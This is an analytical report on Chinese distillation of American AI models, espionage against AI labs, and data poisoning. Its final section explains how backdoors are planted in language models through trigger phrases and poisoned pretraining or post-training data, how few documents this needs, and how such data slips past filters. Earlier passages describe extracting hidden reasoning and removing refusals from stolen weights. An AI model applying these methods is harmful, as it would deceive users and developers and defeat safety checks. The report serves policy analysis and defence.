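| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
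| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages are the totals divided by the number of days, and those for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the counts cover all 92 days. On average, DeepSeek sent requests about half as fast as Alibaba, although its total was much smaller. In two weeks it sent around 80 times as many requests as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Sokhansanj's observation that DeepSeek built excellent models with relatively few requests to Claude was fair in July, but it does not describe DeepSeek's more recent conduct.

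Not every exchange yielded a stolen training example. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. DeepSeek and Moonshot also used Claude to serve customers. Alibaba used it as a research assistant for designing models, and Anthropic does not say how many of the 151 million exchanges were for that purpose.

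At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 exchanges per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. One person couldn't keep that up by hand, so either software was sending the requests or several people were sharing each account. But the rate doesn't show that anyone was distilling. A single programmer with a coding agent can generate hundreds of requests in a day, because the agent sends a new one each time it reads a file or runs a command. The figure is also an average, so a few very busy accounts could have sent much of the traffic.

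The content of the requests is much better evidence. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request, forcing Claude to write out its reasoning before it answered. An ordinary customer might occasionally want to see the reasoning, but would have little use for it in millions of answers. Anthropic also says Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models, although it doesn't explain how it knows what Alibaba did with the answers. It may have learned some of this from the requests, since Alibaba was also using Claude to build the infrastructure for developing its models.

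By contrast, the 300,000 requests from Moonshot's relay over ten days averaged between five and six per account per day, fewer than many office workers would send. A company that looked only for unusually busy accounts would miss the relay.

OpenAI's figures are smaller. Johnson reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 1 July 2026, saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had found 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July. In September it said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity, but that it wasn't sure all of it was connected. It published no evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to give more details "for security reasons". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*, reports that in July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it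 was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have found better evidence in the following two months, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

In a February memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American models, Asia Times reports. According to CNAS, Google has described a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to extract a model's reasoning, but Google did not identify who ran it.

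The companies' accounts broadly support one another. Three competitors have described attempts to extract reasoning, and two of them blame Moonshot. But the public mostly has to trust the companies' identifications. Anthropic's September report lists internet domains and an address for a network of fake dating apps, so other investigators can look them up, but it gives no such list for its distillation cases.

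### The joint advisory and its mistakes

In their advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. All of the accused companies except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report, in which Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime.

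The agencies presumably have sources that the companies lack, but some of the evidence in their advisory was already public. Anthropic had disclosed seven months earlier that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) also says that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly backed the investigation. The advisory is therefore not wholly independent confirmation of what the companies had already said.

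The agencies offer their phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" as an inference and present no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. Public evidence does show that Beijing at least knew about the proxies. In June 2026, the Ministry of State Security issued *AI Transfer Stations*, a warning about services that leak or resell users' private data. The warning also covered backdoors that could be used to spy on developers and operators who substitute cheaper models, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). It does not show whether the ministry knows which laboratories use the proxies to train their models, and it urged caution rather than encouraging their use.

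The advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance, and share what they find with one another. It also recommends that they quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers. The secrecy is meant to keep distillers training on the poor answers instead of switching to another account. SecureWorld points out that a large business customer can look like a distiller. If a company guesses wrong, an honest customer will unknowingly pay for deliberately weakened answers.

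The advisory's lists of copied models are its most detailed part, but they contain a serious mistake. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the models on the list existed. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September.

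DeepSeek released later versions under both the R1 and V3 names, which could explain some of this. An updated R1 appeared in May 2025, too early for DeepSeek to have used GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5, and it was the last R1, as DeepSeek then built its reasoning abilities into the V3 line. V3.1 followed on 21 August, two weeks after GPT-5, and the final V3.2 came out in December, late enough for DeepSeek to have used both American models. If the agencies meant the whole V3 family, their claim about V3 is possible. But the later versions don't explain the stated period, because GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 all came out after mid-2025.

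Most likely, somebody combined evidence from different periods into one list. DeepSeek could still have distilled GPT-4o for the original models and newer models for their successors. But the dates were easy to check, so the mistake should lower our confidence in the details we can't check.

The list for Moonshot has a different problem, because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may download that model, run it on their own computers and use it to build other things, so Moonshot didn't need a false account or a proxy. The agencies seem to have listed every American model they saw Moonshot use, whether or not the use was permitted.

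The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026 and K3 was out by 22 July, which left Moonshot six weeks at most. That is tight but possible if Moonshot used the data only for fine-tuning. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that in July researchers dismissed similar accusations about K3 for lack of evidence. Anthropic's September report doesn't supply that evidence. It says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic may have left something out, or Moonshot may have got the data from a reseller, but it is still odd that Anthropic's report doesn't mention what the agencies treat as a notable theft.

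### Whether the copying is an attack

The best evidence for calling this an attack is how the copiers got access. According to Anthropic, proxy operators open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and use API keys stolen from real companies. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that handling the payments could be money laundering. A partial precedent is Microsoft's December 2024 lawsuit against the operators of a proxy that resold stolen access to OpenAI models, although the proxy's customers were making fake sexual images, not training a rival model.

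Alibaba's persistence strengthens the case. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Even Sokhansanj concedes that a copier might break the computer-fraud law in a situation much like this one. OpenAI and Anthropic had hidden the reasoning that the copiers extracted, so Sokhansanj's trade-secret argument does not apply to it.

The other side can point out that much of this looks like ordinary commerce. The agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, much as some businesses share newspaper subscriptions. SecureWorld reports that the advisory lists "systematic cost optimization" among the companies' new techniques, but any firm with a large AI bill sends its requests wherever they are cheapest, and that isn't hostile. Even CNAS, which wants sanctions against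 the copiers, says the campaigns fit poorly into existing arrangements for sharing information about cyber threats, because they abuse commercial services rather than using malware or breaking into networks.

American developers also train on other companies' models. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab said it had used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its Inkling model, according to Asia Times. This differs from Chinese distillation of Claude, because Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids Chinese companies to use Claude at all. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, would "do nothing" about Chinese distillation and has suggested that the United States could have its own distillation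 regime.

Anthropic would have refused Alibaba even if Alibaba had asked for everything in its own name and offered to pay full price, so the copying depended on deception. Existing law is well suited to punishing that deception, and "fraud" describes it better than "attack". If Anthropic had accepted Alibaba as a customer and Alibaba had then trained a rival on Claude's normal answers, Alibaba would have broken a contract, which is common and not usually called an attack. But tricking the model into revealing reasoning that its owner had hidden is an attack in the computer science sense, though not in the military sense, because it defeats a protection no matter who does it.

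Buying old transcripts is the least like an attack on AI, because SenseTime did not need to send Claude any requests to get them. The users have the strongest complaint, since their conversations were sold without their consent.

### How much copying helps Chinese models

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of Chinese models' ability comes from distillation. A direct test would train the same model twice, with and without the American models' outputs, and compare the results. CNAS explains that outside researchers have neither the Chinese companies' original models nor their data, and that a full-scale experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research institute, has measured some publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on particular tests. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges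 than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no figures and sells the models being copied.

The volume of copied text gives a rough idea of what is possible. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for R1's supervised fine-tuning, and CNAS says the copied text was orders of magnitude larger than that, even when divided among the three companies. This is misleading, because an equal third would be about 8 to 21 times R1's data, and the shares were far from equal. DeepSeek made less than 1 percent of the exchanges, which by Lambert's method is 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than Epoch AI's estimate for R1's fine-tuning.

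The same method gives a very different answer for July 2026. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges would contain roughly 110 to 300 billion tokens, collected in two weeks. If even a tenth of that was good training material, it would be more than R1's whole fine-tuning set. These exchanges came too late to train R1, which was by then a year and a half old, but DeepSeek's next models could draw on Claude's outputs much more than R1 did.

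Token counts, like request counts, measure the companies' effort better than their benefit. The agencies confuse the two when they infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. CNAS argues that the campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the benefit didn't justify the effort. That is a sensible argument that distillation helps, since so many companies continued after losing thousands of accounts. But a company would also make this effort for a moderate saving, so the argument doesn't show that the companies couldn't manage without distillation.

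CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". The remark suggests dependence, though in the quoted words Wang doesn't specify which shortcuts he means. Test results are also inconclusive. Chinese models have come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. We would expect this if Chinese companies had copied the skills that are easiest to copy, but CNAS admits that we would also expect it if they had simply invested in the skills that customers pay for.

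The gap in computing power is another reason to think copying matters. Just Security cites figures that put 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in the United States and 14 percent in China, yet Chinese models have been only about seven months behind on average since 2023. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, has suggested that large-scale distillation may partly explain how they stay so close. A partial role seems right, and it is consistent with what people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters.

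Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to separate copying from a company's own work. Anthropic warned that the model rivals its Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). But Mythos is not open to the public, and Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil it. Zhipu made its own hacking exercises from public data on software flaws, then had another American company's best model solve them and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. So Zhipu seems to have matched Mythos without copying it, but with a lot of help from other American models.

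Blocking the copiers would be the closest thing to an experiment on how much Chinese laboratories depend on copying. Axios reported that Kratsios argued in the April memo that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation. If American companies shut the copiers out and the seven-month gap then grew to 12 or 15 months, that would be good evidence that Chinese laboratories had depended on copying. If the gap stayed the same for a year or two, the agencies' talk of a "critical core" would look badly exaggerated.

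## Spying on the laboratories and theft of model weights

Stealing Claude's weights gives a spy the model itself, rather than the imitation a company gets by copying Claude through its API. Former officials have warned for years that a capable state could carry out such a theft. The documented cases involve engineering documents, an internal forum, phishing emails, a hidden recorder and a Russian who followed a woman's car. None of them is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state.

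### Why spies want the weights

A thief who has a model's weights, the software that runs them and enough chips can use the model without an account, so the developer can't see the thief's requests, refuse them or cut off the service. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) points out that hostile users could exploit a stolen model without supervision and get round its safety mechanisms. The thief can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Other protections, such as programs that watch for dangerous requests, run on the developer's servers and don't come with the stolen files.

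Stolen weights also go out of date, because the developer will soon have a better model. A rival that learns how the developer trained its model can reuse that knowledge to train new models, as long as it has the chips.

Spies may therefore want a laboratory's research as much as its weights, and some research is dangerous by itself. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that on 2 December the NSA warned that leading AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The NSA also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material to read once they can. A spy with a good written account of the discoveries might not need to steal a model.

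### Routes to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research institute RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights. Most involve remote intrusion, insiders, suppliers or physical access.

A remote intruder usually starts without access to the weights. They might trick an employee into opening a file, use that employee's login to explore the internal network, find an account that can read the weights, and copy them out. The last step is hard because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A connection of 100 megabits per second would transfer that in about 22 hours. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 1 megabit per second, the theft would take about three months, which gives staff more time to notice it. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to introduce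 limits on outgoing traffic for this reason.

An insider who can plug a drive into the right machine doesn't have to send the weights over the network. A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The insider might be a spy from the start, or an honest employee whom someone later bribes or threatens.

Suppliers include the cloud companies that house the machines, contractors, and the makers of any software the laboratory uses. Investors can also gain inside access. In *Protecting American Investments in AI*, a War on the Rocks essay, former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst Brian Drake calls venture capital the new "insider threat". He argues that young AI companies rarely ask who is behind a large investment, and that Russian and Chinese surrogates can invest to get board seats and privileged information. A board seat is a good way to learn a company's plans, but a board member would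 normally have no reason to handle the weights.

Physical access ranges from stealing a server to hiding a microphone. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that the laboratories have started to guard against it. OpenAI has recruited former CIA staff and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies to watch its staff. These precautions show that the companies expect spies, but would be sensible even if none had come yet.

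### The forum breach and the phishing emails

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and copied details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of the breach only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. OpenAI's executives had not told the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

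On the scale from exposure to harm, this was a loss, since information left the company. But by OpenAI's account, no foreign state was involved. The executives may have been right, although they passed up the best chance to have someone else check. The breach became part of the argument about China because an employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to the board afterwards that OpenAI was doing too little to stop Chinese spies from stealing its secrets. His worry was reasonable after a lone hacker had got in, but it doesn't show that China was behind the breach.

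The phishing attempts of 2024 have a clearer link to China. In May the security company Proofpoint described emails sent to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The sender asked for help with an AI tool and attached a file that would have installed SugarGh0st, a program for controlling someone else's computer. In October OpenAI said that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected was based in China, had sent its employees similar emails while posing as a ChatGPT user. OpenAI's filters stopped the messages before they reached company inboxes.

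This was a failed attempt to hack a frontier laboratory, probably by hackers in China. The description "based in China" does not establish who employed them. The emails also don't show whether the hackers were after weights, research or something else, since this kind of malware can search for anything on a computer.

### The engineer at Google

Linwei "Leon" Ding's theft from Google is the best-supported case because it was tried before a jury. According to prosecutors, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop between May 2022 and April 2023. He then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection at first. While he was in China, he had a colleague scan his entry badge so that he would seem to be at the office.

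The files described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. They covered how to build the systems used to train models, and did not include a frontier model's weights. While still working at Google, Ding was starting an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could copy and adapt Google's technology.

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to ten. To convict someone of economic espionage, a jury has to find that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, but not that the government asked for the theft. The verdict is therefore strong evidence of whom Ding meant to help, but it doesn't show that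 Beijing sent him.

Prosecutors proved that the documents were stolen, but they didn't have to show that anyone had built a supercomputer from them, so the verdict doesn't establish how much harm the theft did.

### Job applicants with false identities

Anthropic says in its share-offering filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Constantin quotes, that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warns that states and competitors might pressure people after they join.

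Companies list every conceivable risk in such filings to protect themselves if something goes wrong. The warning about pressure on staff is an example. But the sentence about applicants is a statement of fact, and investors could sue Anthropic if it were false, so it is good evidence of attempts.

The quoted passage is much weaker evidence of spying, since Anthropic doesn't identify the applicants' nationality in it or say what they wanted. American prosecutors have brought a series of cases over North Koreans who took remote computing jobs under other people's names, mainly to earn money for their government. If some of Anthropic's applicants belonged to that scheme, a foreign state would have sent them, but perhaps only for the salary. Even someone sent for the salary could do far more damage once inside the company. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, unknowingly hired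 a North Korean and then caught the new employee putting malware on a company laptop.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

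OpenAI put a camera in the conference room where a listening device was found. It filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, coming in and checking behind the television, the FBI says in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Alfozan had no permission to use the room. The complaint adds that he left a bag elsewhere in the building containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that prosecutors also say he used his wife's chatbot account to learn how to build a recorder that would start when people spoke and encrypt what it stored.

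He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

If the prosecutors are right, OpenAI lost more than a recorder behind one television could have captured. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, describes hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. But OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been behind the television only since about 28 September, so most of the recordings must have come from another device or from the same one in other places. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*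 (2026).

In October OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken "model weights, source code, or customer data". That is reassuring about the weights, but the statement doesn't cover recorded conversations. If a jury accepts the prosecutors' account, the case will count as a loss of secrets, some possibly very valuable.

Whether a foreign state was involved is a separate question. Prosecutors have pointed to several connections with Saudi Arabia:

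- Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the royal family, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports.
- The Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for his wife and baby, and after the airline cancelled the flight, a Saudi military official booked another.
- The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail, whatever the amount. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared this to a blank cheque.

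Alfozan's lawyer says that the military official is Alfozan's wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Alfozan is also a partner in a Saudi venture-capital firm alongside a prince, which might explain some of his royal contacts. The consulate's offer is harder to explain as ordinary help for a citizen in trouble, although a government might make it for a well-connected man even if he wasn't its spy.

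On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. "The government doesn't have that." The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answer that their investigation isn't over. Tse's remark shows that almost eight weeks after the recorder was discovered, the government had not given the court a case for espionage. It doesn't clear Alfozan, because a bail ruling decides only whether to keep someone in jail before trial.

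Officials had spoken as if a foreign state were involved. When prosecutors announced the arrest, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, thanked the FBI and promised to protect American intellectual property "from foreign threats". But Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that the complaint doesn't allege spying. The complaint also doesn't explain why Alfozan wanted the recordings. Even if a state turns out to have been involved, it would be Saudi Arabia, an American partner, which fits badly with a claim about adversaries "above all China".

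### The Russian outside Palantir's offices

The evidence for a state's role is much stronger in the Palantir case, but the connection to AI is weaker. In November 2026 a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian, for stalking, document fraud and acting as an agent of Russia. The FBI says the Russian government recruited, directed and paid him. The indictment doesn't name his target, but its description matches Palantir, which makes data-analysis and AI software for armies, including Ukraine's.

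Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, reports that D'iu photographed employees' laptop screens at cafés near the company's offices in Palo Alto. He carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could operate remotely to collect data from any employee nearby. He posed as a food-delivery driver to check who lived at which address, and followed one woman's car for nearly 30 miles until she called the police. He received $45,000 in cash for this work, in three payments. Before each handover, D'iu sent his handlers a photograph of a dollar bill's serial number, which the courier checked to make sure he was paying the right man.

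The court filings don't say whether the Wi-Fi equipment collected anything, so, as an attempt to get into Palantir's systems, the operation belongs on the second step. It did real harm to the woman D'iu followed. He told investigators that his handlers had chosen Palantir because it was helping Ukraine. An American official quoted in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026) gave the same reason for what he called a "state-sponsored operation". Russia might therefore have treated a maker of artillery shells in much the same way.

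The methods would work just as well against an AI laboratory, because engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic also go to cafés and $45,000 is very little money for an intelligence service.

### How well the laboratories protect their weights

RAND's 2024 study also sets out five security levels for laboratories. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a laboratory could probably prevent from stealing its model weights.

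| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One skilled hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
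| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not confirm the report independently. Either rating would mean that neither company could reliably keep out skilled government hackers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating describes the companies' security, not the models. It therefore doesn't mean that Claude or ChatGPT is easy to trick.

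Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact number, because an outsider could miss strong defences that the company keeps quiet about, or weaknesses that the company itself doesn't know about. But it matters less for the main finding, which Anthropic had already conceded.

According to Faisal, Anthropic said in a risk report published in August that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. It had not designed its current safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine several software flaws that nobody else knows about, and it described both as "out of scope". Companies rarely exaggerate their own weaknesses, so this is better evidence than the anonymous sources. Anthropic added that no other frontier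 developer's security was good enough either. That claim is more convenient for Anthropic, which is in a poor position to know how well its rivals protect themselves.

Anne Neuberger, who was deputy national security adviser under President Biden, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories spend too little on security given the risks they themselves describe, and that the government should require more. ynet notes that better protection would be expensive. A laboratory that gives fewer people access to its weights may also slow down its own researchers.

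States also do not always use methods as elaborate as those at levels 4 and 5. Russia's operation against Palantir cost far less than $1 million, judging by the known payments. Ding needed only a work laptop and a cloud account. The levels cover only the weights, so a laboratory could reach level 5 and still have a recorder behind a television in its conference room.

### Weakness and attack

A low rating is evidence only of exposure, the first step on the scale, because RAND could give a laboratory the same rating whether or not any government had tried to steal from it.

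Hacktron AI, a security company, provided stronger evidence of weakness because its researchers actually got in. They started on 23 July 2026 with a flaw connected to Discourse, forum software from an outside supplier. With help from Anthropic's Claude, they got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and eventually into the internal GitHub environment where OpenAI keeps private code. They told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws, cancelled the affected logins and paid them $6,500, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

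Hacktron's researchers were testing OpenAI's security and reported what they found, so the episode shows only exposure to foreign attacks. If a foreign intelligence service had done the same thing, it would count as access, the third step. Private code isn't the same as model weights, although a thief who had the weights might need some of the code to run them. The break-in proves that the route existed, and someone hostile might have found it first. If OpenAI's records showed a stranger using the same flaw in June, that would be evidence of an attack.

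Some developers have lost control of their models' weights, but the known cases did not involve spies. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. People found out about both leaks because the files appeared in public.

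The security reviews behind the *Financial Times* report, as Faisal describes them, warn of catastrophic misuse if someone steals the companies' best models, but they don't report any such theft.

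## Tampering with models and the data they learn from

Laboratories train their models partly on web pages that anyone can write, so a saboteur may be able to change how a model behaves without the access to a laboratory's computers or staff that a spy needs to steal its weights. Researchers have shown that a few hundred planted documents can put a backdoor into a small model, and a network of Russian websites seems to be trying to influence what chatbots say. But there is no publicly known case of a foreign state planting a backdoor in an American model.

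### How a backdoor gets into a model

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights so that the right word becomes slightly more likely. A model trained on many letters learns that "sincerely" often follows "Yours". In the same way, if an odd phrase in the planted documents always comes before a certain kind of text, the model can learn to produce that kind of text whenever the phrase appears.

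In post-training, the developer uses a smaller set of examples to teach the model to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. A saboteur who tampered with these examples could teach the model to comply with those requests whenever the trigger phrase appears.

The saboteur would choose a phrase that hardly anyone types, so that the model works normally for everyone else, including the people who test it. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible combinations, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all. Testers might find the trigger sooner because a similar phrase sometimes sets off part of the behaviour, but in other experiments similar phrases mostly had no effect.

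A trigger can also be a situation. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering, describes a hypothetical coding model that writes flawed programs only when it recognises American code, for example from the naming habits of federal contractors. If it did this rarely enough, the flaws would look like ordinary mistakes.

General political bias is much easier to find than a backdoor because it shows up in ordinary answers. Developers can also look for backdoors in a model's internal calculations. Banerjee and Aarne say this often works where testing fails. But a frontier model can have trillions of weights, so a thorough search is expensive.

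The saboteur's options depend on how much access they have:

| Route | Access needed | What could go wrong for the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Planting text on the web for pretraining | None inside the company | The developer may never collect the text, may filter it out, or may train the backdoor away later |
| Planting examples in post-training data | Usually an insider, or a contractor who supplies data | The collection is smaller, and records may show who added what |
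| Swapping the finished weights for a doctored copy | The computers that store or run the model | The new file won't match the fingerprint that the developer computed from the original |
| Damaging the weights directly | The same computers | The model gets noticeably worse than earlier saved copies |
| Planting pages for a chatbot to find when it searches the web | None inside the company | The chatbot may ignore the pages or refute them |

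Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false page planted online can make their answers wrong without altering the model. If the page disappears, the chatbot can no longer find it. Material that has shaped the model's weights keeps its influence until further training removes it or the developer replaces the model.

### What experiments show

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that a saboteur had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. If that were true, larger models would be safer because they learn from more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

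The backdoor worked with 250 documents in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent. If the attack had required 0.1 percent of the training data, a saboteur would have had to plant about 600 times as much text.

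The same pattern appeared in post-training. Souly and colleagues taught a version of Meta's Llama to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The researchers acknowledge that these experiments do not amount to a complete attack on a commercial model. A model that outputs gibberish is of little use to a spy, and a more complicated behaviour might take more documents. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and earlier research is inconclusive. When they continued training on clean text, a related backdoor gradually weakened. The largest model they tested was also much smaller than a frontier model.

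Developers also filter their training text. Banerjee and Aarne give an example in which 250 documents are enough to poison a model with five trillion weights, and a filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text. The saboteur would then have to plant 1,000 times as much, or about 250,000 documents. Banerjee and Aarne emphasise that this is a tiny fraction of the training text, which is a good reason not to rely on filters alone. But publishing 250,000 documents unnoticed is far harder than publishing 250.

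Filters also have a deeper problem, because data that looks harmless by itself may be harmful in a mixture. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model on requests to name a bird. When the request came from "Michael", the example answer was an obsolete name from an 1838 book. After training on these examples alone, the model answered about 8 percent of Michael's unrelated questions in a 19th-century manner. When the researchers added examples in which other users got bird names still in use, the figure rose to 72 percent. The model rarely answered other users this way.

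The clean examples made the backdoor stronger by providing a contrast. If the training data contains only Michael's requests, the old-fashioned style could go with either birds or Michael. Once the data includes other people getting modern names, Michael is the better explanation. A developer who tested the suspicious examples separately might therefore find almost nothing, add them to a larger collection, and end up with a backdoor.

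The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. In one test, the trigger raised the share of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 percent. In another version, Clarke and colleagues hid the lesson in lists of numbers with no readable sign of it. That method requires the model that writes the lists and the model that learns from them to start from the same weights, so foreign saboteurs would probably have to steal a closed American model's weights before using it against that model.

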